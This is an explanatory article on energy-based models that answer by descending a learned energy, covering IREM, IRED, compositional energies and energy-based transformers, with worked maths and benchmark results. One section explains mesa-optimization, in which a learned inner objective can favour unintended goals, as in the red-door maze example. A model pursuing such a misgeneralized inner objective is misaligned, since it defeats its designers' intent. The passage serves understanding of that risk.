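# Energy-based models that infer by optimizing a learned energy at test time

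## Energy functions, prediction by optimization, and the idea of a mesa-optimizer

An energy-based model is a machine-learning model that scores possible answers to a question instead of producing an answer directly. It uses a learned energy function, E(x, y), which takes an input x and a candidate answer y and returns a single number that is lower when the two match better. This function is now usually a neural network. To get an answer, a separate procedure holds x fixed and searches for a y with low energy. The search runs in steps, so the model can use much more computation on some inputs than on others. Much of the recent interest in these models comes from the hope that extra steps will give better answers on hard problems. They also matter to AI safety, because a system that searches for whatever scores well on a learned measure may find answers its designers never wanted.

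### Scoring answers instead of producing them

Most neural networks compute y = f(x) by passing the input through a fixed stack of layers, so an easy input takes as much arithmetic as a hard one. An energy-based model instead takes both x and a candidate answer y as input and computes an energy for the pair. In an example from *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006), x is a photograph and y is one of six labels, such as "truck" or "animal". The model computes the energy of each label and returns the label with the lowest. Checking every candidate is easy when there are six, but if the task is to restore a damaged photograph, y could be any possible image, and the model needs a way to find a good candidate without trying them all.

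The ordinary network is a special case of this scheme. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that if the energy is the squared distance between y and f(x), its lowest point is f(x) itself, which the network finds in one evaluation. Other energies can have more than one lowest point. Suppose the task is to name a number whose square is x, and x = 4, so both 2 and −2 are right. A network that must output one number, trained by squared error on examples of both, will settle on their average, 0, which is wrong. The energy (y² − x)² is zero at 2 and −2, and 16 at 0. Plotted against y, it has two valleys with a hill between them. This plot is the energy landscape for x = 4, and a different x has a different landscape.

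### Why an energy need not be a probability

There is a standard way to turn energies into probabilities, which physicists call the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(−E(x, y′)) over all candidates y′.

With three candidates whose energies are 1, 2 and 4, the exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 0.521, gives probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%. The sum Z(x) is called the normalizing constant, or partition function. It is easy to compute for three candidates but infeasible for most interesting problems. There are 9⁸¹ ways to fill an 81-cell Sudoku grid with digits, roughly 2 × 10⁷⁷, and there is no shortcut for summing a general neural network's values over all of them. For continuous answers, the sum becomes an integral over a space that may have thousands of dimensions, and for some energies the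 integral is infinite.

A model that only has to choose an answer does not need to compute Z(x), which is the same for every candidate y and so cannot change their order. LeCun and colleagues concluded that working with probabilities is costly, and advised against it for tasks that can do without them. Without normalization, however, energies have no fixed unit. An energy of 3 for one puzzle and 5 for another does not show which answer is more trustworthy, and the energies of two separately trained models may be on different scales.

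### Prediction by descent

When y is continuous and the energy is smooth, the usual search method is gradient descent. The gradient ∇E gives the direction in which the energy rises fastest as y changes, so the procedure moves y a little the other way:

y ← y − α∇E(x, y).

Here α is the step size. Each update is a refinement step, and the network's weights do not change during it.

The energy E = ½(y − 6)² has its minimum at y = 6 and gradient y − 6. Starting from y = 0 with step size α = 0.5, gradient descent moves y to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, halving the remaining distance each time. If it stops once the gradient falls below 0.1 in size, it takes 6 steps and ends at y ≈ 5.91. The flatter energy E = 0.1(y − 6)² has the same minimum, but its gradient is only 0.2(y − 6), so each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance and the same stopping rule takes 24 steps. The shape of the energy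 function determines the number of steps here, so the second problem gets more computation without anyone specifying it in advance.

After the 24 steps in the flat bowl, y is about 5.52, much further from the bottom than in the steep bowl, because the gradient can be small either near the bottom or where the ground is flat. The number of steps also depends on the step size. With α = 5, the flat bowl takes a single step. If the steps are too large for the slope, y moves away from the bottom. In a bowl five times as steep as the first, with α = 0.5, y goes from 0 to 15 to −7.5 and then further out with each step. The number of steps therefore reflects curvature and step size. It also reflects the difficulty of the problem only if training has given harder problems landscapes that take longer to descend.

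*EqC* (2026) describes a robot controller that refines short sequences of actions by descending an energy, and that can stop once the gradient's magnitude falls below a threshold. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, one threshold reduced the average to 11.1 steps and saved 65.3% of the computation, which implies a full run of about 32 steps. The success rate was 94.2%, against a baseline of 94.0%, so most of the later steps were evidently unnecessary for those tasks.

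Plain gradient descent stops at any stationary point, a candidate where the gradient is zero, even if the answer is wrong. In the square-root example, a search that starts at exactly y = 0 stays there, at a local maximum of the energy. With small steps, a search that starts slightly to the right of 0 ends at 2, and one that starts slightly to the left ends at −2. Larger problems can have a worse kind of stationary point called a spurious minimum, which is a low-energy candidate that is not a correct answer. The gradient is zero there, just as it is at a correct answer.

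### From Hopfield networks to deep energies

Computing by descent on an energy is older than deep learning. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a memory made of two-state units with symmetric connections, work for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, goes through the mathematics. Each unit sᵢ is +1 or −1, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j. Leaving out thresholds, the energy is

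E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ.

The units update one at a time. Each adds up the influences on it, hᵢ = Σ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ, and sets its state sᵢ to the sign of the sum. If sᵢ and hᵢ have opposite signs, flipping sᵢ changes the energy by 2sᵢhᵢ, which is negative. So no update can raise the energy, and since the network has finitely many states, it must eventually stop changing.

Hopfield set the connections by a formula that puts chosen patterns at the bottoms of valleys in the energy, so that lowering the energy restores a damaged pattern. In a simulation by Dehghani with 400 units and 18 stored patterns, the network fully recovered a pattern after 28% of its units were flipped. However, the proof shows only that the network reaches a local minimum, and some local minima are false memories, called spurious minima. For instance, a majority vote of three stored patterns can be stable even though its energy is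 higher than that of a true memory (about −3N/8 against −N/2, for N units).

Hopfield defined his energy functions by formula, including those he later wrote with David Tank for optimization problems. LeCun and colleagues brought together a large family of methods that learn the energy function instead, and they distinguished the energy from the loss. Each time the model is used, it searches for an answer that minimizes the energy. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the loss, and a low loss means that the search tends to end at the right answers.

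For years, researchers kept learned energies simple in their dependence on y so that an efficient search would exist. In a typical model for tagging the words of a sentence, each tag interacts only with its neighbours, so dynamic programming can find the best sequence exactly. Belanger and McCallum (2015), in *Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, dropped this restriction. Their energy was a deep network over the whole answer, and they searched it by gradient descent. The main task was to choose which of many labels apply to an item. Since a yes-or-no label has no gradient, they let each label take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. The network could learn which labels go together, but the search was no longer guaranteed to find the lowest energy.

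### Three ways to train an energy

Training data contain correct answers but no energies, so E has no target values to fit. Fitting probabilities instead would require the normalizing constant, which depends on the weights and is intractable. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, review the main ways around this problem for probabilistic models. The models most relevant here use three broad training approaches, one of which doesn't use probabilities at all.

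Contrastive training lowers the energy of correct answers and raises the energy of others. Without the second step, the model could give every answer the same low energy, which would make it useless. Maximum likelihood, the standard method for fitting a probability model, works this way. It lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of samples drawn from the model's own distribution, and the two effects cancel once the samples resemble the data. Belanger and McCallum used a variant that finds one wrong answer with low energy and a large error, then trains the model to keep that answer's energy above the right answer's by a margin. The result depends on which wrong answers training visits. Drawing fair samples from the model takes long random walks, so practitioners often run short ones that start at the data. Dai and Du note that these rarely reach energy minima far from the data,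 so spurious minima there can survive training. The problem grows with the size of the answer. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) uses another method because the number of wrong answers whose energy must be raised grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Unrolled training runs the search during training. It starts from an initial guess, takes a fixed number of refinement steps, compares the final y with the correct answer, and sends the error back through all the steps to adjust the weights. Belanger, Yang and McCallum (2017), in *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, trace the method to 2012 work by Justin Domke and find it substantially more accurate than the earlier margin-based training. Each step contains a gradient of the energy with respect to y, so the weight update needs gradients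 of gradients. Software can compute the required products without building the full matrix of second derivatives, but training can still become unstable. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026), which describes a model for puzzles such as mazes, reports sending the error back through only the last 7 descent steps to reduce computation, and clipping large gradients to keep training stable.

Unrolled training rewards a good answer at the last step, which is a weaker condition than having the energy's minimum at the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 6 and training allows one step from 0 with α = 0.5. The energy ½(y − 12)² has gradient −12 at the start, so the step lands exactly on 6 and the loss is zero, even though the minimum is at 12. A second step would move the answer to 9, and further steps would bring it toward 12, with the energy falling throughout. Belanger and colleagues recognized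 this problem. Some of their experiments worked well with only three steps, and they conceded that such a short run may no longer count as energy minimization. They also found it important to keep the number of steps the same in training and in use, which is a drawback if one hopes to give hard problems more steps. Later work tries to reduce this dependence by varying the number of steps during training. *Energy-Based Reasoners*, for example, mostly draws it at random between 15 and 21, and always uses 21 in evaluation.

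The third approach, denoising or score supervision, trains the slope of the landscape directly. It takes a correct answer y, adds random noise of size σ to get a corrupted version ỹ, and trains the network so that

∇E(ỹ) ≈ (ỹ − y) / σ².

A descent step from the corrupted answer ỹ then moves back toward the correct answer y. If the correct answer is 6, the corrupted one is 8 and σ = 1, the target gradient is 2, which is the gradient of ½(y − 6)² at 8. The normalizing constant drops out because it does not depend on y, and training requires neither samples from the model nor a run of descent. Diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, learn from the same kind of signal. However, the network learns the energy's gradient only where corrupted answers fall. A little noise covers only a narrow region around the data, but a lot of noise blurs the energy landscape, so training usually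 covers a range of noise levels.

### Noise and repeated attempts

Plain descent goes to whichever valley it starts above. One remedy is to add randomness to each step:

y ← y − α∇E(x, y) + √(2α) ξ,

where ξ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. This is Langevin dynamics. With very small steps and a long enough run, it visits candidates in proportion to their Boltzmann probabilities, and it never needs Z(x). At practical step sizes the match is only approximate. Many recent systems use Langevin noise more loosely, with a strength set by hand, as a way of exploring. In the square-root example any noise at all knocks the search off the hilltop at 0. Gladstone and colleagues add it so that training reaches parts of the landscape that a direct path to the minimum would miss and leave badly shaped. It isn't always worth having. *OpenEBFM* (2026), which describes a language model that refines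 an internal state by descent before it generates text, leaves the noise out because updates without it were more stable in large-scale training.

The other remedy is to search several times from different random starting points and keep the result with the lowest energy. Gladstone and colleagues call this self-verification, since the same energy function is used to guide each search and rank the results. It needs no second model, and because all the candidates are for the same x, their energies can be compared without computing probabilities. Unlike descent alone, it requires the energy function to rank separate minima correctly. Unrolled training and denoising train the network to indicate which direction lowers the energy from a given point, but neither directly compares the energies of separate minima. If a spurious minimum has lower energy than the right answer, more attempts make it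 more likely that one of them finds that minimum, and self-verification will then select it.

### Base optimizers, mesa-optimizers and inner objectives

These models involve two optimizations, one over weights during training and one over answers during use. AI safety researchers have a vocabulary for this, although they developed it with a different kind of system in mind. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns internal structure, not results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

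The training process is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through settings of the weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. Usually the network it produces is like the bottle cap, a set of well-tuned responses. But training might also produce a network that itself runs a search, which they call a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"). The objective that guides this search is the mesa-objective, or inner objective. Programmers don't write this objective; training selects it because it led to good results on the training data. On other data, it may favor different behavior than the training loss would. They illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent whose inner objective is to reach a door and one whose inner objective is to reach something red earn identical rewards in training. In a maze with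 blue doors and other red objects, the second agent will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

They summarize the relation in two lines, in which θ stands for the weights and π for the behaviour the network chooses:

θ* = argmax over θ of the expected value of O_base(π_θ), where π_θ = argmax over π of O_mesa(π | θ).

Training picks the weights whose chosen behaviour does best on the base objective, and the behaviour is whatever does best on the inner one. Unrolled training of an energy has nearly the same form:

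θ* = argmin over θ of the expected loss of ŷ_θ(x), where ŷ_θ(x) ≈ argmin over y of E_θ(x, y).

We use an approximation sign because a few steps of descent may not reach the minimum. In both cases, the training loss depends on the inner function only through the outputs it leads to, so quite different inner functions can do equally well in training, as the bowl with its bottom at 12 did.

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) worried mainly about unintended search, where training produces an optimizer inside a network not designed to contain one. In an energy-based model, by contrast, the designers write the descent loop and can read off the energy at every step. Hubinger and colleagues call this arrangement, in which only the objective is learned, hard-coded optimization. They suggest it as a possible safeguard, because a search that is already there reduces the benefit of learning a hidden one,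 and because designers may be able to train the objective directly. But they add that a learned objective remains underdetermined on inputs unlike the training data. Whether the learned energy counts as an inner objective depends on whether the concept is defined by the origin of the search or the origin of the objective.

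## IREM and IRED: solving algorithmic problems by descending a learned energy

Between 2022 and 2025, Yilun Du, first at MIT and then at Harvard, worked with several groups of colleagues on networks that solve small algorithmic problems, such as adding matrices or finding shortest paths, by descending a learned energy. A program can generate any number of these problems, grade the answers exactly and make harder versions on demand. Researchers can therefore directly test the hope behind these models, that a network trained on easy problems will solve harder ones if it takes more refinement steps.

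### How IREM trains and answers

*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called IREM. Each training round starts with a problem x, its correct answer y, and a candidate y⁰ filled with random numbers between −1 and 1. The program takes N = 5 refinement steps of size λ = 100, computes the squared error ‖y⁵ − y‖², and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This is unrolled training with two changes.

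The first change is to send the error back through the last step only. On the shortest-path task this cut memory use to about a third and left the error almost the same (0.0274 against 0.0287). It also changes what the network learns. If y⁴ counts as fixed, the loss is ‖y⁴ − λ∇E(x, y⁴) − y‖², which is zero when

∇E(x, y⁴) = (y⁴ − y) / λ.

This is the denoising rule with λ in place of σ², except that the corrupted answers are the network's own unfinished outputs instead of the correct answer plus random noise.

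The second change is a replay buffer, which stores candidates from earlier rounds. Some rounds start from a stored candidate instead of a random one. Each round takes five steps, so a candidate that is reused twice has taken 15, and the loss still penalizes any difference from the right answer. Without the buffer, the loss would apply only after five steps from a random start, which could leave the energy minimum somewhere other than the right answer. The buffer reduced the shortest-path error from 0.0491 to 0.0287.

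To answer a new problem, IREM starts from random numbers and descends until the energy has stopped changing for several steps, so it needs no separate network to decide when to halt. Du and colleagues tuned the step size λ by hand at test time so that the energy fell smoothly, and found that harder problems needed smaller values. This tuning uses only the energy, so it doesn't leak the answers. But moving the same distance takes more steps when the steps are smaller, so some of the extra computation on harder problems came from this manual choice rather than from the model.

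### Large gains on addition, almost none on matrix inversion

The main experiment had six tasks. Three used graphs: copying the value on every edge, deciding which pairs of nodes are connected, and computing the shortest distance between every pair. The networks trained on graphs of up to 10 nodes, and the harder test used graphs of 15. The other three tasks were adding vectors of 400 numbers, filling in the missing half of a 20 × 20 matrix with simple structure, and inverting a 20 × 20 matrix. For addition, the harder test drew numbers between −2.5 and 2.5 instead of −1 and 1. For inversion, it used matrices whose inverses are more sensitive to small changes.

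The four comparison networks had roughly as many parameters as IREM. They were an ordinary feedforward network, a recurrent network, a network that learns when to halt (PonderNet), and a feedforward network that repeatedly refines its own output. The table gives the mean squared error on the larger or harder problems.

| Task | Feedforward | Best of the three iterative baselines | IREM |
|---|---|---|---|
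| Edge copy | 0.3124 | 0.3113 | 0.0019 |
| Connected components | 0.3460 | 0.2766 | 0.2171 |
| Shortest path | 1.4089 | 0.1083 | 0.0464 |
| Addition | 0.7029 | 0.1577 | 0.0021 |
| Matrix completion | 0.2720 | 0.2102 | 0.2074 |
| Matrix inverse | 0.2150 | 0.2123 | 0.2083 |

IREM's error was more than 300 times smaller than the feedforward network's on addition, but only 3% smaller on matrix inversion, a negligible difference. Its inversion error was 0.0108 on problems like those in training and about 19 times higher on the harder matrices, and descending the energy for longer did not bring it back down.

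The edge-copy result is less impressive than it looks because the feedforward baseline barely learns to copy. Its error is 0.31, while answering zero everywhere would give about 0.33, since the edge values are uniform between −1 and 1. Du and colleagues attribute this to the networks being too narrow to copy the whole graph at once. The wiring probably matters too. IREM's energy network receives each candidate edge value alongside the input value it should match, so it only has to compare two numbers. The feedforward network has to reconstruct each edge from features of the two nodes it joins.

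Other experiments in the paper gave better evidence that extra steps help. After training with 5 steps on graphs of at most 10 nodes, IREM could use more steps to handle graphs of 30 nodes, while the recurrent network could not. IREM also trained with 5 steps on noisy photographs, but at a noise level well above the training range, its output kept improving for up to 100 steps. Image quality at that noise level reached 23.4 decibels, against 18.6 for the best earlier method. At a noise level within the training range, the methods were about equal.

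Du and colleagues reported that IREM gained little when the answer was short, as in deciding whether a count is odd or even. It also struggled when answers had to be discrete, as they are in many of the puzzles people most associate with reasoning.

### The 3-SAT argument

The 2022 paper also gives a theoretical reason to learn an energy instead of a solver, using 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three variables, any of which may be negated. The task is to set every variable to true or false so that all the clauses hold.

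A simple energy for this problem is the number of clauses that an assignment violates, so a solution has energy 0. Computing it for a formula with 91 clauses takes 91 quick checks. Finding a solution is harder. With 20 variables there are 2²⁰ assignments, about a million, and every further variable doubles the number. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption in complexity theory, every algorithm's running time grows exponentially on the worst formulas.

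Du and colleagues concluded that a network that maps every formula to a solution in one pass would have to grow exponentially with problem size, while a network that computes the energy would grow only polynomially. They thought this would also help generalization. Graph networks and transformers already do polynomially more computation on larger inputs, so an energy learned on small formulas has some chance of staying correct on large ones.

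This compares a network that finds a solution with an energy that only scores one. Something still has to find the assignment that scores 0. If descent could always find it in a polynomial number of steps, one could write those steps out as successive layers and get a feedforward solver of polynomial size, which the hypothesis rules out. So on some formulas descent must either take exponentially many steps or end at a wrong assignment. The computation has moved from the network into the search, and Du and colleagues concede in passing that finding the minimum would in principle take a similar amount.

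A practical claim about training remains. The weights need to encode only the rules of the problem, training can use a short, inexact search, and the user can run a longer search when a problem warrants it. This seems right, but a longer search helps only if it makes progress, which complexity theory does not guarantee. The 2022 experiments did not test this on 3-SAT. They used tasks such as addition, matrix inversion and shortest paths, which all have fast exact algorithms.

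### IRED: ten landscapes from smooth to sharp

Two years later, *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024) introduced IRED, which aims to make both training and search easier. Training through a run of descent was slow and unstable, and the resulting energy landscape could have many local minima. The paper gives 3-SAT as an example of a bad landscape, with steep minima surrounded by flat regions where the gradient is little help. IRED learns ten landscapes for each problem instead of one.

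Each landscape has its own noise level σ. To train it, the program shrinks the correct answer y slightly and adds Gaussian noise ε,

ỹ = √(1 − σ²) y + σε,

and trains the network so that ∇E(x, ỹ) ≈ ε. This is denoising supervision again, so training needs no run of descent.

More noise gives a smoother landscape. In the earlier example of the square roots of 4, the valleys for 2 and −2 merge into a single valley at 0 when σ² is above 0.8, and separate when it is lower. The search starts in the smoothest landscape, where there are few places to get stuck, and finishes in the sharpest, where small errors raise the energy the most. This is a form of annealing, named after the slow cooling of metal. Because the valleys shrink toward 0 by a different amount in each landscape, the program rescales the candidate when it moves to the next one. If the correct answer is 6, its valley lies at 3.6 when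 σ = 0.8 and at 4.8 when σ = 0.6, so the program multiplies the candidate by 4.8/3.6. Within each landscape, it takes several refinement steps and rejects any that would raise the energy.

Since denoising does not compare distant valleys, IRED adds a contrastive loss. The program corrupts the correct answer into a wrong one, adds the same noise to both, and computes their energies E⁺ (correct) and E⁻ (wrong). The loss is

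−log[exp(−E⁺) / (exp(−E⁺) + exp(−E⁻))].

If the correct answer has energy 1 and the wrong answer has energy 3, the loss is about 0.13. If the energies are swapped, the loss is about 2.13. Reducing the loss lowers the energy of the correct answer relative to the wrong answers that training produces.

On the matrix tasks, IRED barely improved on IREM, with the error for harder inversions falling from 0.2083 to 0.2063. The differences were larger on discrete problems, where the table shows accuracy first on problems like those in training and then on harder ones. "Diffusion" is an ordinary diffusion model that produces answers by removing noise, without an energy.

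| Task | IREM | Diffusion | IRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 93.5% → 24.6% | 66.1% → 10.3% | 99.4% → 62.1% |
| Graph connectivity | 94.3% → 89.8% | 61.6% → 61.3% | 99.1% → 93.8% |
| Path-finding | 90.4% → 88.4% | 45.2% → 46.9% | 92.6% → 91.9% |

The Sudoku networks trained on boards with 31 to 42 digits filled in, while the harder test boards had 17 to 34. A recurrent network that passes messages between cells scored 99.8% on the easier boards, slightly better than IRED, but only 28.6% on the harder ones. The connectivity graphs grew from 12 nodes in training to 18 in the harder test, and the path-finding graphs from 15 to 25. The path-finding score is lenient, since it checks only whether the first move brings the traveler closer to the goal.

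Du and colleagues compared one refinement step per landscape with several, before adding the contrastive loss. In Sudoku, the extra steps helped most on the harder problems, as one would hope. Accuracy rose from 45.1% to 59.7% on the harder boards and from 98.8% to 99.3% on the easier ones. In path-finding, the gains were similar for small and large graphs, at about 8 and 9 points. For matrix inversion, going from 10 steps to 40 lowered the error on harder problems by only about 2%, from 0.2110 to 0.2063, though Du and colleagues call the improvement substantial.

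More steps cannot fix some of the remaining Sudoku failures, because the network sometimes gave an invalid board a lower energy than the correct one. In those cases, even a perfect search would have returned the wrong board. Newer models have since surpassed these scores. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard puzzles, *Energy-Based Reasoners* reports 99.4% from a single attempt, and Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, report 99.996%.

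*VFScale* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) retested IRED's training on mazes and showed more clearly how it fails on larger problems. A model trained this way on mazes of up to 6 × 6 cells solved every 6 × 6 test maze but only 6% of the 15 × 15 ones. Generating 161 candidates and keeping the one with the lowest energy raised this to 11%. Even using the true solution to pick the best candidate raised it only to 17%, so poor ranking was part of the problem, but most mazes had no good candidate to pick.

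Zhang and colleagues then added a loss that makes energy rise steadily with distance from the right answer, and another that smooths the energy landscape. With the same number of candidates, the success rate rose to 70%, and a tree search over the denoising steps raised it to 88%. Better training of the energy accounted for most of the gain, since the same tree search reached only about 13% with IRED's original training. Their Sudoku results with that original training were also much lower than the 2024 paper suggests: 32% on boards with 33 digits given, 2% with 25 and none with 21. It isn't clear why the two papers differ.

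### Adding up energies learned on small pieces

IREM and IRED learn one energy for a whole problem and rely on it to stay accurate as the problem grows. One can instead learn an energy for a single rule and add up as many copies as the larger problem needs. Dai and Du describe the sum as a logical "and". If each energy is 0 where its rule holds and large elsewhere, the total is 0 only where all the rules hold. For learned energies this is only approximately true, and it requires the energies to have similar scales.

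Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, demonstrated this with the eight-queens puzzle, which asks for eight queens on a chessboard with no two sharing a row, column or diagonal. They trained a network on only the eight rows of one solved board. It learned to assign low energy to a row with exactly one queen and high energy to a row with none or two. They applied this energy to every row, column and diagonal and added the results. This is the wrong rule for diagonals, many of which must be empty in any solution, but it worked better than training a separate energy for them. The average energy was about 131 for correct boards, 137 for boards with one misplaced queen, and 151 for random boards.

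Finding the low-energy boards was harder than recognizing them, because a sum of energies tends to have many local minima. On the simpler four-queens puzzle, descent with Langevin noise found a valid board in only 5 of 100 runs. Oarga and Du instead ran many searches, which they call particles, in parallel. At each of 100 steps, the program computes every particle's energy and redraws the set with Boltzmann weights, so low-energy candidates get copied and high-energy ones disappear. It then adds noise to each particle and takes a gradient step. With eight particles, this method solved four-queens in 99 of 100 runs.

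On eight queens, the search produced 9 valid boards out of 100 with 8 particles, 87 with 128, and 97 with 1,024. The best competing neural solver produced 41. The competitors also trained on that single board, which severely disadvantages methods that learn from whole boards. The search was also slow, taking 85 seconds for 25 boards, compared with about 8 for the best competitor.

Oarga and Du also tested their method on 3-SAT. They trained an energy function on single clauses, summed one copy per clause to get the energy of a whole formula, and then adjusted the sum using complete formulas with known solutions. Without that adjustment, the method solved 57 of 100 formulas with 20 variables. With it, the method solved 91, compared with 58 for the best earlier neural solver. On formulas with 50 variables, their respective scores were 43 and 37.

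These results support the concern about where the computation goes. With 1,024 particles and 100 steps, the search scores about 100,000 candidates, which is roughly a tenth of the work of trying all of the million or so possible assignments for a 20-variable formula. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ assignments, and the same amount of search solved fewer than half of the formulas. With only 8 particles, it solved 2 out of 100. The average answer to the larger formulas violated fewer than one of the 218 clauses, so the search usually came close, but a formula is solved only when every clause is satisfied. Conventional SAT solvers handle formulas of this size in a fraction of a second.

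Results on other puzzles were mixed. In graph coloring, where neighboring nodes must have different colors, the method usually left some conflicts, but fewer than earlier neural networks did on most kinds of graph. On 20 small crosswords, it got 80.4% of letters and 50.5% of words right, compared with 78.0% and 60.0% for a language model that explored several lines of reasoning.

Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models*, ran Oarga and Du's public code and got 75 valid eight-queens boards out of 100, compared with the published 97. They traced the difficulty to the shape of the individual energies. Suppose one rule has the energy (y² − 1)², which allows both 1 and −1, and another has 0.1(y − 1)², which favors 1. The sum is lowest at 1, but it also has a spurious local minimum near −0.95, with an energy of about 0.39, and descent that starts on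 that side ends there.

They solved this by restricting each learned energy to a convex function of the candidate, roughly a single bowl. A sum of convex functions is convex, so adding more rules cannot create a false valley. The method found valid boards in all 100 eight-queens runs, using 64 starts and 50 steps each. It also reduced the number of conflicts on every kind of graph they tried. On 3-SAT it did slightly worse than Oarga and Du's method, satisfying 99.59% of clauses against 99.85%.

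Convexity requires the search to allow a fraction of a queen on a square, or a mixture of colors on a node, and the lowest-energy point may be such a mixture. A final step must round it to a real answer, which isn't guaranteed to obey the rules. Roketlishvili and colleagues point out that an efficient general way to guarantee this would amount to a fast algorithm for problems like 3-SAT, and they do not claim to have one. Their method correctly colored all 100 complete graphs, where every node needs its own color, but only 29 of 100 random graphs of one common type. On the two hardest kinds of graph, neither method produced any valid colorings.

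## Energy-based transformers: how they are built and trained

The networks in the previous section solved small problems with fixed rules. In July 2025, Gladstone and colleagues, including Yilun Du, applied unrolled training to ordinary text and video with an architecture they call the energy-based transformer (EBT). The paper was an oral presentation at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

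Today's large language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and are trained mostly to predict the next token. An ordinary transformer passes the text so far, called the context, through its layers once and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An energy-based transformer (EBT) takes in the context and a candidate set of probabilities, and outputs one number, the candidate's energy. The candidate starts as random noise, and refinement steps turn it into a prediction.

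### One token through the loop

Suppose the context is "the quick brown" and the next token is "fox". The text models had a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, but this example uses only "fox", "dog" and "the", with invented numbers.

The program first draws a random score for each token, say 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which gives probabilities of 28%, 57% and 15%. A transformer represents each token as a vector, called its embedding. The program can average the three embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, to get one vector for the candidate, and feed it to the transformer along with the vectors for "the quick brown". The transformer returns an energy, and backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, finds how that energy would change with each score. If the gradient is (−0.004, 0.002, 0.002) and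 the step size is 500, subtracting their product from the scores gives 2.2, −0.1 and −1.4, and the probabilities become 89%, 9% and 2%. The second step starts from these new scores.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the real next token. Here the first step lowers it from 1.27 to 0.12. When the trained model writes text, it picks a token from the final probabilities, adds it to the context and starts again from new noise.

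The EBT assigns an energy to a whole forecast, meaning a probability distribution over the next token, rather than to a single token. After "the quick brown", a good forecast puts most of its probability on "fox", and after "she bought a" it spreads the probability over many nouns. In both cases the descent has one best forecast to reach, even if many tokens could come next. The EBT has trouble with images because they don't have a single best prediction.

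### Keeping the next token out of the input

An ordinary transformer trains on every position in a passage at once, because training on one token at a time would be very slow. Its layers use attention, a weighted average through which each position takes in information from others. A mask sets the weights on later positions to zero, so in "brown fox" the prediction after "brown" cannot use "fox".

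An EBT needs more than this mask, because its predictions are also inputs. A passage of n tokens becomes 2n vectors, n for the real tokens and n for the candidate predictions. The candidate for the fourth position has to attend to "the quick brown" and to itself. If it could also attend to the real "fox", the model would learn to copy the answer. Gladstone and colleagues also blocked attention between candidates, since otherwise each prediction would depend on the random starting values of all the earlier ones.

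The real tokens attend only to real tokens, as in an ordinary transformer. Each candidate attends to real tokens and to itself, but not to other candidates. This is harder to compute, because standard attention is a matrix multiplication in which all positions share one list of vectors. The program therefore first computes each candidate's attention scores for the real tokens. In each row of the resulting table, it overwrites the entry just after the last permitted token with the candidate's score for itself, blocks everything further right, and applies the softmax. It then takes the candidate's weight for itself out of the table and multiplies it by the candidate's own vector.

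This roughly doubles the computation of an ordinary transformer. A simpler version runs all 2n vectors through standard attention with a larger mask, but its attention layers need four times as much computation as an ordinary transformer's.

### Gradients of gradients

After one refinement step, the candidate is

y₁ = y₀ − α∇ᵧE(x, y₀).

To reduce the loss L(y₁), training needs the derivative of y₁ with respect to the network's weights θ. Since y₁ depends on θ only through the gradient ∇ᵧE, this requires a second derivative of E, taken once with respect to y and once with respect to θ. Written out in full, it would be a table with one entry for each pairing of a score with a weight. For the smallest text model, which has 6.18 million weights outside the embeddings, the table would have about 3 × 10¹¹ entries for each predicted token.

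Fortunately, training never needs the whole table. Let v be the gradient of the loss with respect to y₁. Then

∇θ L = −α ∇θ [v · ∇ᵧE(x, y₀)], with v held constant.

The expression in brackets is a single number, so one more pass of backpropagation can differentiate it. The result is a Hessian-vector product, where the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. The compute required grows in proportion to the size of the model, as it does for ordinary backpropagation.

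By the usual estimate, a forward pass through a model with P parameters takes 2P arithmetic operations per token and a backward pass takes 4P, so ordinary training takes 6P. A refinement step in an energy-based transformer needs a forward pass and two backward passes, or 10P, and the extra candidate vectors double that to 20P. One step therefore takes about 3.3 times as much compute as training an ordinary transformer on the same token. The main pretraining runs used two steps, or about 6.7 times as much compute per token. Gladstone and colleagues call these estimates approximate.

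Second-order gradients also create practical difficulties. *Energy-Based Reasoners* describes writing custom GPU code for them, although its Sudoku model has only 1.8 million parameters. *OpenEBFM* reports that the standard tools for splitting a model across GPUs do not yet handle these gradients efficiently, which limited its largest model to what fits in one GPU's memory.

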